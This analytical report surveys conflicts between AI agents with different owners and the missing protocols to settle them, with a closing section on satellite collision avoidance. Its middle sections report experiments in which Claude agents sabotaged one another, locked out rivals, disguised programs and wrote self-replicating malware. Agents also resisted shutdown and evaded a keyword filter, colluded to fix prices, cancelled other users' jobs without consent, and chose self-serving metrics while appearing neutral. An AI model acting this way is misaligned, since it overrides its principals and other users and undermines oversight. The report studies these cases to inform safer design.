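# The missing protocols for conflicts between AI systems that act faster than people can intervene

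## What counts as a conflict between AI systems, and what a protocol must do

Two AI systems conflict when they set out to do things that cannot both happen. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, gives a simple example from software development. Two engineers, Alice and Bob, each run a coding agent (an AI program that edits files by itself) on the same project. Alice's agent starts to repair a security bug in the login code just as Bob's agent starts to reorganise that code to remove duplication. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The paper describes three possible outcomes. The two sets of edits may clash when someone tries to combine them, one may silently overwrite the other, or they may combine into code that looks right but is wrong.

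An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here Alice or Bob. The login code is shared state, which means anything that several agents can change. Network settings and a stock exchange's list of open orders are also shared state. A conflict exists when two systems' intended actions cannot all be carried out, or their goals cannot all be achieved. A protocol is a shared set of messages and rules that independently built systems follow when they interact, as browsers and websites do when they exchange pages.

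Disagreement alone does not make a conflict. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* that two agents can hold contradictory pictures of the same network and do no harm until one of them changes something. Ownership also matters, because if Alice ran both coding agents, she could tell one of them to stop. When the agents have different principals, neither principal has that last resort, and a settlement has to come from an agreement between the principals, a rule they accepted earlier, or a third party they both recognise.

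Clashes over shared code are common, but the available counts don't show how often the agents involved have different owners. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for approval, from coding agents in 2,807 software projects. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two such requests were open at the same time. When the researchers tried to merge one pair of requests per project, 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same agent product collided, as did 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products. In about a quarter of the collisions that the merging software reported, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted. The product doesn't reliably indicate the owner, since one engineer may run two products and two engineers may run the same one. Cross-product pairs also made up only 0.5% of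 all the simultaneous pairs. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, found that 27.67% of 107,026 agent requests collided with the project's main code. They left out every request that had already merged, which probably raises the figure.

### Conflict, failed coordination and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents that share a goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude, cooperating at someone else's expense. The paper defines "conflict" more broadly than we do here, as any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. This includes the slow exhaustion of a shared fishery.

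AI systems can fail to coordinate even when they share the same aim. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules under which they pull to the left. Both models aimed to let the ambulance through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a milder case, an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name.

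In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At least two of them had to give up, however well they communicated. Agents that want the same outcome can follow a plan that one of them announces, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. When their aims are incompatible, announcing a plan only reveals the conflict, and there still has to be a way to decide who yields.

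A message system that helps agents settle disputes can also help them fix prices. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, told each to maximise its own profit, and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. They still matched one another's prices to the penny after the experimenters removed every direct channel and left only a public price list.

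The login example is a borderline case between conflict and failed coordination. Alice wants secure code and Bob wants tidy code, and both could get what they want if the repair were done first and the reorganisation afterwards. It is still a conflict by the definition above, because the edits cannot both go ahead as planned. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists several recurring causes of such conflicts, including incompatible goals, competition for a resource, partial information, divided authority and bad timing. An agent that finds its edits gone cannot tell directly whether the cause was a conflicting instruction or bad timing, so a protocol has to work before anyone knows the cause.

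### The six jobs of a conflict protocol

A protocol for conflicts has to identify the other party, detect the clash, hold the contested action, decide who yields, enforce the decision, and record it for review or appeal. Published proposals divide the work differently. Qian and colleagues want agents to declare their plans in advance, software to find and report overlaps, people to have the power to override, and every principal to be able to audit the result. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) names three functions for shared systems outside the agents: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. Neither list makes holding the contested action a separate step. It should be one, because a correct decision is of little use if the action has already happened.

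Alice needs to know that an agent is making the other edits and that Bob is responsible for it, so identification must include more than the program's name. This difficulty came up in July 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record one participant's objection that login sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit trail is worth building only if it leads to a lasting owner.

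Detection can fail even when the software works as designed. Git, the standard tool for combining code, reports a conflict when two changes touch the same lines or when one deletes what the other edits. Xu and colleagues describe two kinds of conflict that it misses. In the first, one agent changes a function so that it needs an extra input, while another adds a line that calls the function the old way. Each change works alone and Git merges them, but the program no longer builds. In the second, which is worse, the merged program may build and run even though the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. Timing also matters, because if agents declare their plans, software can find an overlap before either has done the work.

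Holding an action means stopping it from taking effect while the dispute is open. This does little harm in a code repository, where a proposed change can wait for days. Holding is impossible for two aircraft on converging paths, so any rule for them has to produce a safe action at once. Some systems, such as automatic halts that stop activity when a measure crosses a threshold, hold actions without deciding who was right.

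A protocol can settle a conflict in several ways. A tie-break rule sets in advance which side yields. An arbiter, either a person or a program, has authority to decide conflicts between others. Escalation passes an unresolved conflict to a person with that authority. The agents could also bargain with each other, but proposals differ on whether to allow this. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, allows only precedence rules set beforehand or escalation, arguing that nobody can properly audit a deal that agents made in ordinary language. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* includes direct negotiation among the methods it compares, partly because agents may need to keep some information confidential. The objection in *SARC* is a strong one where someone may later contest the outcome, but a rule written in advance covers only the disputes its writers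 foresaw. *SARC* also only sketches how to deal with agents outside the organisation that deploys the system, which is the problem Alice and Bob face once they work for different companies.

Without enforcement, a ruling is only advice. One common arrangement uses a coordinator, a program that puts the participants' messages and actions in a single order and enforces the rules between them. It might reject the losing agent's edits or carry out a rollback, which restores the state from before an action. Rollback works better for files than for payments to strangers or movements of physical machines. The coordinator must also control the shared state, because an agent that can write to the files by another route can ignore the ruling.

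The record lets each principal check afterwards what happened, who decided and on what information. Without it, no one can correct a bad rule or challenge a wrong decision. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter markets with "no court to appeal to". Any such court would need at least a log that both sides can verify.

This report measures every case that follows against these six jobs, and few systems do all of them. Git, for example, detects one kind of clash, holds the merge and keeps a history of who submitted what. It leaves the decision to people, and it has no way to settle the matter when people with equal authority disagree.

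### Two meanings of "faster than people"

People cannot referee all of these clashes as they happen, and the phrase "faster than people" covers two separate reasons.

Sometimes the harm is done before a person can react. A clash between trading algorithms, for example, may begin and end within a second. In a lower-stakes case, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, and the agents wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A person could have shut the queue down but could not have decided each request individually.

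In other settings, such as coding with AI agents, people have time to review any one decision, but there are too many to review them all. In a test by Qian and colleagues, decisions by Claude agents took tens of seconds, and a pull request can stay open far longer. But *n* open pull requests form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 requests give 45 possible conflicts and 100 give 4,950. Xu and colleagues counted 580,913 pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time across 1,129 projects. That is an average of more than 500 pairs per project, though the busiest projects probably account for many of them.

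When AI systems clash too fast for people to react, people can write the rule beforehand and study the record afterwards, but escalating to a person during the event is useless unless something first holds the action. If there are instead too many clashes for people to review, software can filter them and pass on the few that need human judgement. A hold can give people time to react, but if thousands of actions are waiting, the person in charge still has too many to review.

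### What is absent

There is no general protocol for these conflicts, meaning one that works across different fields and that independent owners have widely adopted. Agents do have general standards for other purposes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent find and use external tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents describe themselves and pass tasks to one another. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the project's announcement *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Qian and colleagues argue that neither standard covers agents with independent principals, and they call the layer that would do so "simply missing". They are promoting a candidate for that layer, which gives them a reason to stress the gap.

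Recent work at standards bodies also seems to focus on matters other than conflicts between agents. At the July 2026 meeting of the IETF, a non-binding show of hands went 154 to 51 in favour of a working group on agent communication, and 124 to 38 against the scope that its proponents had drafted. That draft dealt mainly with sessions and with carrying context from one agent to the next, and did not cover who should yield in a dispute. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on agent standards in February 2026. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out plans to encourage protocols developed by industry and open-source groups, along with research on security and identity. In October, Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, described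 many groups working on matters such as identity, authorisation and discovery. She does not list conflict resolution, but she does not present her list as complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that no group is working on it.

Some automated systems already have rules for handling conflicts. Janz and colleagues call relations between agents "comparatively neglected", but they note that mobile telephone networks have had standards for coordinating automatic functions that compete over the same radio settings since Release 10 of the industry's specifications. Airliners and stock exchanges also have working rules, each written for one kind of action and one set of participants.

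## Three Claude agents with incompatible orders on one server

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which agents with incompatible orders met on one server and no rule settled which of them should yield. Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A fourth virtual machine ran a backend, the part of an application that works on a server out of the user's sight, written in Python. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that one copy had orders to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs for each model it tested.

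The server can store all three rewritten versions as files but run only one as the live service. It did hardly any of the six jobs of a conflict protocol. It did not show the agents who the others were or whom they worked for. It did not hold contested changes during the dispute, and no rule or arbiter determined which migration should go ahead. Each agent also had root access (full administrator rights), so it could impose its preference on the other two. The researchers could read the agents' reasoning afterwards, but this record did not help the agents during the dispute.

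### Escalation and its four endings

All the models soon interpreted the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it while protecting their own. Agents shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts to keep doing so automatically, and disabled one another's accounts. Some disguised their programs as routine system software or as a rival's work, and Anthropic describes part of the code as self-replicating malware. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) points out that nobody had told the agents to attack, and no outside hacker took part.

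The published reasoning of one agent, running on the model Mythos Preview, shows how force can look like the responsible choice. The agent considered removing the other two agents' administrator rights. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless contest that would leave the live service unusable. Nobody on the server had authority to end that contest, so an agent that wanted it over had to win, give up or find a way to negotiate.

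Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent took away the others' access, for example by locking their accounts. A run ended in passivity if all but one agent refused to continue. A truce required every agent to agree to a resolution, whether by standing down or by some other arrangement. The remaining runs had not settled when the four hours were up.

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with the newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, or about 118 of 120.

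The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force more quickly. On a real server, even a temporary lock-out could do lasting harm, because restoring an account does not recover the requests the service failed to answer in the meantime.

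Truces became possible when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents had no built-in way to message one another, so they used text files and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to saved changes. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. An agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote "My peers have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly itself. With a protocol, the agents could have known from the start who else was working on the server and under what orders, which they instead had to discover through sabotage. Anthropic did not report a test in which the agents had that information from the start, so it is unclear how much of the fighting it would have prevented.

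### A tournament that the agents devised

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents invented a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each of the three languages, and the winner kept control of the code. This has some merit because all three agents can check the result of a performance test, and the dispute can end without any of them losing access to the server.

The Rust agent proposed the contest expecting that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it called for an "objective, verifiable criterion" and described the proposal as self-serving but principled. It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and it reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the code, and gave up their users' instructions.

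An objective measure can still favour one side. Rust has a reputation for speed, so a speed test suits it. A test of how many of a company's engineers could maintain the new code might have favoured Go or TypeScript. People usually avoid this problem by choosing the measure before anyone knows whom it will help, or by letting a third party choose it. The agents could do neither, because they wrote their tie-break rule during the dispute and no third party was present.

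*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay on the experiment, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for without a say. This is slightly unfair to the agents, since the orders were incompatible and two users would have lost under any settlement that left all three orders unchanged. But the users might have preferred a different settlement. Someone who wanted the backend in Go because the rest of the company's software is in Go would not care which version ran fastest, and might have paid for a second server or dropped the project. The essay is therefore right in its main point, that the agents' agreement cannot replace the users' acceptance of the result.

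Anthropic counts both the tournaments and the runs in which agents stopped and asked for a human as truces, but only the second kind left the decision to people. The 98% figure counts agreements among agents and does not show how often those agreements respected what the users wanted.

### An artificial test with identical agents

The researchers supplied both the contradictory orders and the administrator rights, and the essay notes that the two rarely occur together in normal use. It treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates but not how often such conflicts arise. The test also covered only one task, which left almost no room for compromise. Alice and Bob, the engineers with overlapping edits to the login code, could both have got what they wanted by taking turns, but that would not settle a conflict between Rust, Go and TypeScript.

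In each run, all three agents were copies of one Claude model. In other experiments, Anthropic found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. This could make a truce easier, because a proposal that appeals to one copy will probably appeal to the others. It could also make escalation worse, because all three copies may use force at the same time. Agents from different companies might behave differently in either respect, and Anthropic expects that agents in real use will not all be Claudes.

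Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, though it does not describe the case. The system card for Mythos 5, a safety report that Anthropic published in June 2026, also describes an unplanned clash. In a slightly faulty software set-up, many independent Mythos 5 agents shut down other agents that shared their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some used disguised names or decoy programs. Some also misidentified what was shutting them down, as the agents on the migration server had misidentified what was interfering with them. They blamed a keyword filter and changed their vocabulary to get past it.

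### Time for a person to step in

A person could have stopped any of these runs. The individual attacks were automated and fast, but the conflicts lasted from minutes to hours, long enough for the server's owner to suspend every account. But nobody was watching, and according to Anthropic, the agents' requests for human help had no recipient.

Paying attention would not have been enough either. If the three orders had come from three people, each could have stopped only one agent. Only someone with authority over the server, or over all three users, could have decided which migration should go ahead. People failed to stop the fighting because they weren't paying attention and lacked the authority, and much less because they reacted too slowly.

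In TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, warned that two agents could cause an incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority, and that agents can make thousands of decisions before a security team notices anything unusual. He recommended giving agents only the permissions their task requires, keeping logs, requiring human approval for sensitive actions, and building a kill switch. Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, called conflict a "foreseeable outcome" when agents have competing objectives and the means to act. Companies that sell security have a commercial reason to stress such dangers, but Fowler's advice is conventional.

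Tighter permissions would have stopped an agent from locking the others out, but agents with ordinary rights to update the service could still have kept replacing one another's versions of the backend, because nothing would have settled which version should run. For that situation, the essay on the truce proposes that the system running the agents should stop them when it detects contradictory instructions or repeated overwriting, and hand the decision back to people. This safeguard depends on one party controlling the system.

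Developers could also change the agents themselves, but this involves a trade-off. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation treats the sabotage as overeager goal pursuit and expects that more aggressive training could let even subtle mistakes set off conflicts. He also warns against training agents to yield too easily. When OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. An agent that readily drops its own task for a group's plan will start fewer conflicts, but others can more easily draw it into collusion, such as the price-fixing in Anthropic's own study.

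### Crowded queues and unmerged code

Agents can also get in one another's way when their orders are compatible. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate flooded the queue with 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted about one in 20,500. A single program sending 30 requests a second would take about 22 hours to send 2.4 million.

No agent was trying to harm another. Asking more often slightly improves one agent's chances, but when every agent does it, the queue fills with requests and none of them benefits. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on good practice might help, depending on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. The essay on the truce instead recommends request quotas and waiting times that the system enforces. Enforced limits are safer for agents with different owners, since an agent that ignores a voluntary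 limit gains an advantage over those that respect it.

Anthropic also tested how well larger teams combine their work by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a discussion forum and a shared code repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for the older models. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

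Newer models merged most of their changes, but agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding each other's files. Anthropic measured what proportion of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, and for these two models the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial shared code. Dividing up the files prevents conflicts when the work can be divided, but it would not have helped the three agents on the migration server, because they all needed to control the same service.

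The researchers also varied how the teams were organised. Some teams received only a request to work together, some received a list of roles, and others had a chief executive agent from which the rest were ordered to take assignments. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad. The essay on the truce attributes this to the chief executive's lack of power, since the role existed only as text in the agents' instructions and the agent holding it could not cancel work or control a budget.

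### A thousand agents with one owner

Three months later, a much larger team did well under very different conditions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days to formalise the theorem with a researcher's guidance, and the new team started with 47 smaller results from that work.

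One agent led the team and 999 helped. The team received a list of 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. The lead had orders to divide the work, and the helpers had orders to expect assignments from it. Every agent could write to a shared database, which the team used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A database of this kind can act as the coordinator in a conflict protocol, with a simple tie-break rule. It puts simultaneous claims in order, gives the task to the agent whose claim came first, and shows the next agent that the task is taken. Agents submitted finished proofs to a common Git repository, where a grading program checked them.

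The lead's authority also came only from written instructions, as the chief executive's did in the game experiment. This weakens the essay's explanation of why the game teams did badly. The Fermat team had a newer model, a task that splits into many separate proofs, a database for claims and an exact test of whether each piece was correct. No test can measure as precisely whether a game is fun. Because all these differed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

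Agents with one owner and one goal can still clash. When Martin and colleagues put teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They solved this by giving each agent its own machine, which removed much of the shared state. In an earlier engineering project at Anthropic, a team of agents with a common goal got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Their work had gone smoothly while each agent could pick a different failing test, but the kernel was one large task that nobody had divided.

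The Fermat experiment also shows that software can check actions as fast as agents take them. An automatic classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran. It was meant to keep the agents within safety limits, not to settle disputes between them, but a conflict protocol could hold contested actions at the same point. Anthropic could install the classifier because it controlled all 1,000 agents and every machine they used, but no one has that control when the agents belong to different companies.

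### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides more direct evidence on agents with different users. The study simulated groups of people who share a resource, and compared having a single agent serve everybody with giving each person their own. The conflicts were milder than on the migration server and left room for useful compromises. Such encounters are already possible outside simulations. As the paper points out, DoorDash lets several people's agents add to one group food order.

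In the test closest to the login example, four users each wanted a faulty pull request repaired and merged before a software release. Their agents shared one or two machines for testing code, and there was not enough time to merge everything. Separate agents that could exchange messages achieved 81% of the best possible value with the model Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. A single agent serving all four users achieved 92% and 93%. The separate agents rarely merged the most valuable changes first, although each could do its own job.

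The gap was larger when researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate agents running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, or 7% when they could not exchange messages, while a single agent achieved 64%. Large teams often failed because agents did not act. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

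This test also included agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen, which cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so scoring agents on total output would have rewarded them for overriding other users. The exact counts are uncertain because an AI model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

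Simple rules helped. In the release test, the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent announce which pull request to drop. The teams then reached 97% of the best possible value, more than a single agent had achieved without those instructions. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone. In another test, agents placed shared food orders and travel bookings, often before reading the other agents' messages. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any change. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised this only to 47.4%, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

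These remedies all need someone who can set priorities or change the platform, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may have no lead agent and no added guidance.

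## Satellites that dodge automatically without a right-of-way rule

Earth orbit is also a shared workspace where nobody sets priorities for everyone. SpaceX's Starlink internet network has more than 11,000 satellites that avoid other objects without waiting for a person to approve each move. If the other object is a working satellite, it may be able to move too, and no general rule settles which of the two should. The US military warns all operators, including those in Russia and China, of possible close approaches. But Samson (2026) points out in *Space Stability Is Strategic Stability* that nobody has to act on a warning, and that there is "no common understanding of what right-of-way is in space".

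### From a predicted orbit to a manoeuvre

Collision avoidance starts with an ephemeris, a forecast of a satellite's position and velocity that includes any manoeuvres its operator has planned. Operators send these forecasts to a US Space Force squadron, along with an estimate of their likely error. The squadron compares them with one another and with its own forecasts, and alerts the operators of any two satellites that may pass too close. NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX (2021) describes this process, which looks about a week ahead. The squadron bases its own forecasts on tracking data, so they leave out manoeuvres that operators have planned but not announced.

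The operator, or a computer on the satellite, then estimates the probability of a collision. In simplified form this is *P* = Pr(*d* < *R*), where *d* is the distance between the two satellites' centres at closest approach and *R* is the sum of their radii. Nobody knows *d* exactly, so *P* depends on the uncertainty in both forecasts as well as on the expected distance. The satellite moves if *P* is above a threshold, usually 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American communications satellites, that Starlink now uses 3 in 10 million. SpaceX (2021) described a typical manoeuvre as a single burn along the satellite's direction of travel, about 12 hours before closest approach.

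Automatic dodging works well against debris, which cannot dodge, but two working satellites may both respond to the same warning. Suppose their orbits cross and both are due at the crossing point at the same moment. Satellites in low orbit travel at more than 7 km per second, so arriving a seventh of a second late puts a satellite about 1 km behind its original position. Either satellite could avoid the collision by arriving late, but if both are late by the same amount, they still collide. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, concludes that operators of two manoeuvrable satellites need a fast way to communicate. Airliners solve the same problem with equipment that coordinates which aircraft climbs and which descends.

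A manoeuvre can also affect satellites that had no part in the original encounter. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, explains that when one fleet moves, another fleet's forecasts may be wrong until it receives the new path. The second fleet may then move too and create new close approaches, though Oktenli does not think such a cascade is inevitable.

### OneWeb and Starlink in 2021

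OneWeb, an internet company that competes with Starlink, launched 36 satellites on 25 March 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, had to climb past Starlink-1546, which was orbiting at about 450 km. On 30 March the Space Force estimated that the two would come within about 60 metres of each other on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision, according to SpaceNews.

According to a chronology SpaceX later gave the FCC, OneWeb emailed on the evening of 1 April, and SpaceX replied within minutes that its satellite could manoeuvre. In a call the next afternoon, SpaceX offered to move the satellite manually, but the two companies agreed to wait for the next warning message. In a second call less than two hours later, OneWeb decided it could not wait, because its satellites need more time to prepare a manoeuvre. SpaceX said it then turned off Starlink-1546's automatic avoidance system at OneWeb's request.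 OneWeb-0178 moved on the morning of 3 April, about 41 hours after the first email. The Space Force calculated that the satellites passed 1,120 metres apart.

OneWeb's account was less flattering to SpaceX. Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and so had switched the system off. The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* reprints his complaint that having an automated system was not enough if the other operator "won't understand what yours is trying to do".

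The companies met the FCC on 20 April. SpaceX wrote afterwards that both had agreed there was no near miss and that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied making the offer and stood by its account. Both had a commercial interest in the FCC's view of the incident. SpaceX wanted permission to move 2,825 planned satellites to lower orbits. OneWeb opposed this and was asking the FCC to stop SpaceX from relying solely on its automatic system.

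Neither company disputes that SpaceX switched the system off and that OneWeb moved. SpaceX's figures help explain why switching it off mattered. During the talks, the warnings that SpaceX considered valid put the probability of collision between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and Starlink satellites at that time dodged when the probability reached 1 in 100,000. Both satellites therefore had a reason to dodge. According to SpaceX, the probability had fallen below the level that would concern either company by the time OneWeb-0178 moved, but OneWeb had committed to a plan before the better data arrived.

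The Verge's *OneWeb, SpaceX satellites dodged a potential collision in orbit* (2021) quotes Samson asking what the point of an automatic system is "if you have to turn it off" when a collision threatens. Turning it off made one satellite's path predictable, so the other's operator could plan around it, but the engineers had to improvise this hold by telephone. They could easily have chosen the opposite arrangement, as in March 2020, when the same two companies first coordinated over a close approach and the Starlink satellite moved automatically.

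### The 200-metre approach and the dispute over data

In the second case, in December 2025, a Kinetica 1 rocket operated by the Chinese company CAS Space put nine satellites into orbit. According to SpaceX, one of them then passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, complained on social media that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of satellites already in orbit. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (Wall, 2025) notes that he did not identify which of the nine had come so close. The rocket carried satellites for the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nepal as well as China.

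CAS Space replied that it chooses every launch window to avoid known satellites and debris, and offered to help establish the details. It later added that the approach, if confirmed, had happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, when its mission was over. Any further coordination was therefore up to the satellites' operators. Another Chinese company, Emposat, had provided tracking and control services for nearly all of the satellites. In *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, its vice president, Cao Meng, told Ma that the 200-metre figure needed checking because the United States can only observe Chinese satellites from outside. He added that companies could not settle data sharing and avoidance rules without governments.

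CAS Space may well have followed its procedures, but a launch window that avoids known objects does not protect other satellites two days later. According to SpaceX's 2026 report to the FCC, the required launch screening ends before the Space Force has catalogued the new satellites, which can take from a day to several weeks. SpaceX reduces the risk to others by releasing its own satellites at about 300 km, where there is little traffic, and uploading forecasts of their paths within hours. Cao's doubt about the distance is reasonable because the figure comes from SpaceX, but it is also a reason to share data. Precise forecasts from the Chinese satellite's operator would have made the distance easier to check and the approach easier to avoid.

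Missing data can also leave people only hours to discuss a problem instead of days. Starlink describes an encounter in late 2025 with a satellite whose operator did not share its forecasts. Until five hours before the encounter, the two satellites were expected to pass about 9,000 metres apart. The other satellite then manoeuvred, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. Starlink's tracking system, which uses cameras on its satellites, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour. An automatic system helps in such a case only if the other satellite does not move again.

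In October 2026 SpaceX urged all satellite operators to publish their flight paths and planned manoeuvres. It had counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Starlink had met about 650 other manoeuvring satellites during the year, and only about half of their operators shared flight-path data. Chinese and Russian organisations are prominent among those that do not, but Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that some American, European and Japanese ones also refuse. Xiao and Fu (2025) attribute such reluctance to national security, commercial secrecy and fear of misuse in *Navigating the overcrowded orbit*, a Chinese commentary on the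 December dispute.

Shared data can also be wrong. SpaceX told the FCC that some operators' forecasts show physically implausible paths and that others understate their uncertainty. SpaceX said OneWeb's forecasts also understated their uncertainty in 2021, so it gave less weight to the most alarming warnings. Even perfect forecasts would not settle which operator should move its satellite.

### Agreements between pairs of operators

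Some operators have answered that question by making agreements with each other. In 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) had to move its Aeolus satellite away from a SpaceX Starlink satellite after what ESA's director of operations called poor coordination. SpaceX blamed a computer bug for the failed communication. By 2021, ESA had worked out an arrangement with SpaceX and described the company as very cooperative.

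NASA's agreement with SpaceX goes further by including a tie-break rule. If a Starlink satellite and a NASA spacecraft may collide, the Starlink satellite moves and the NASA spacecraft keeps to its planned path. The stated purpose is to make sure that the two do not "inadvertently maneuver into one another". The Starlink satellite can therefore calculate its manoeuvre using the NASA spacecraft's planned path.

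The rest of the agreement keeps that knowledge up to date. SpaceX sends its forecasts at least three times a day, and NASA supplies screening results just as often. If NASA has to make an unscreened manoeuvre within 24 hours, it must contact SpaceX, and it must give at least eight hours' notice of an emergency change of path. SpaceX must report satellites that can no longer manoeuvre. When a fault stops a Starlink satellite from moving aside, the NASA spacecraft may have to move instead.

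Enforcement is weaker because each side promises only "reasonable efforts", and the agreement creates no legal claims beyond those that already exist. That may be enough for two organisations that work together on other projects and both want to avoid a collision, but it would reassure rivals less.

SpaceX has a more flexible arrangement with operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits on their way elsewhere, as OneWeb's do. The operator of the passing satellite is responsible for moving it well before the encounter, and Starlink takes over closer to the time. Starlink can therefore still move if the other operator does too little or nothing. This arrangement also means that the engineers do not have to talk to each other before every manoeuvre.

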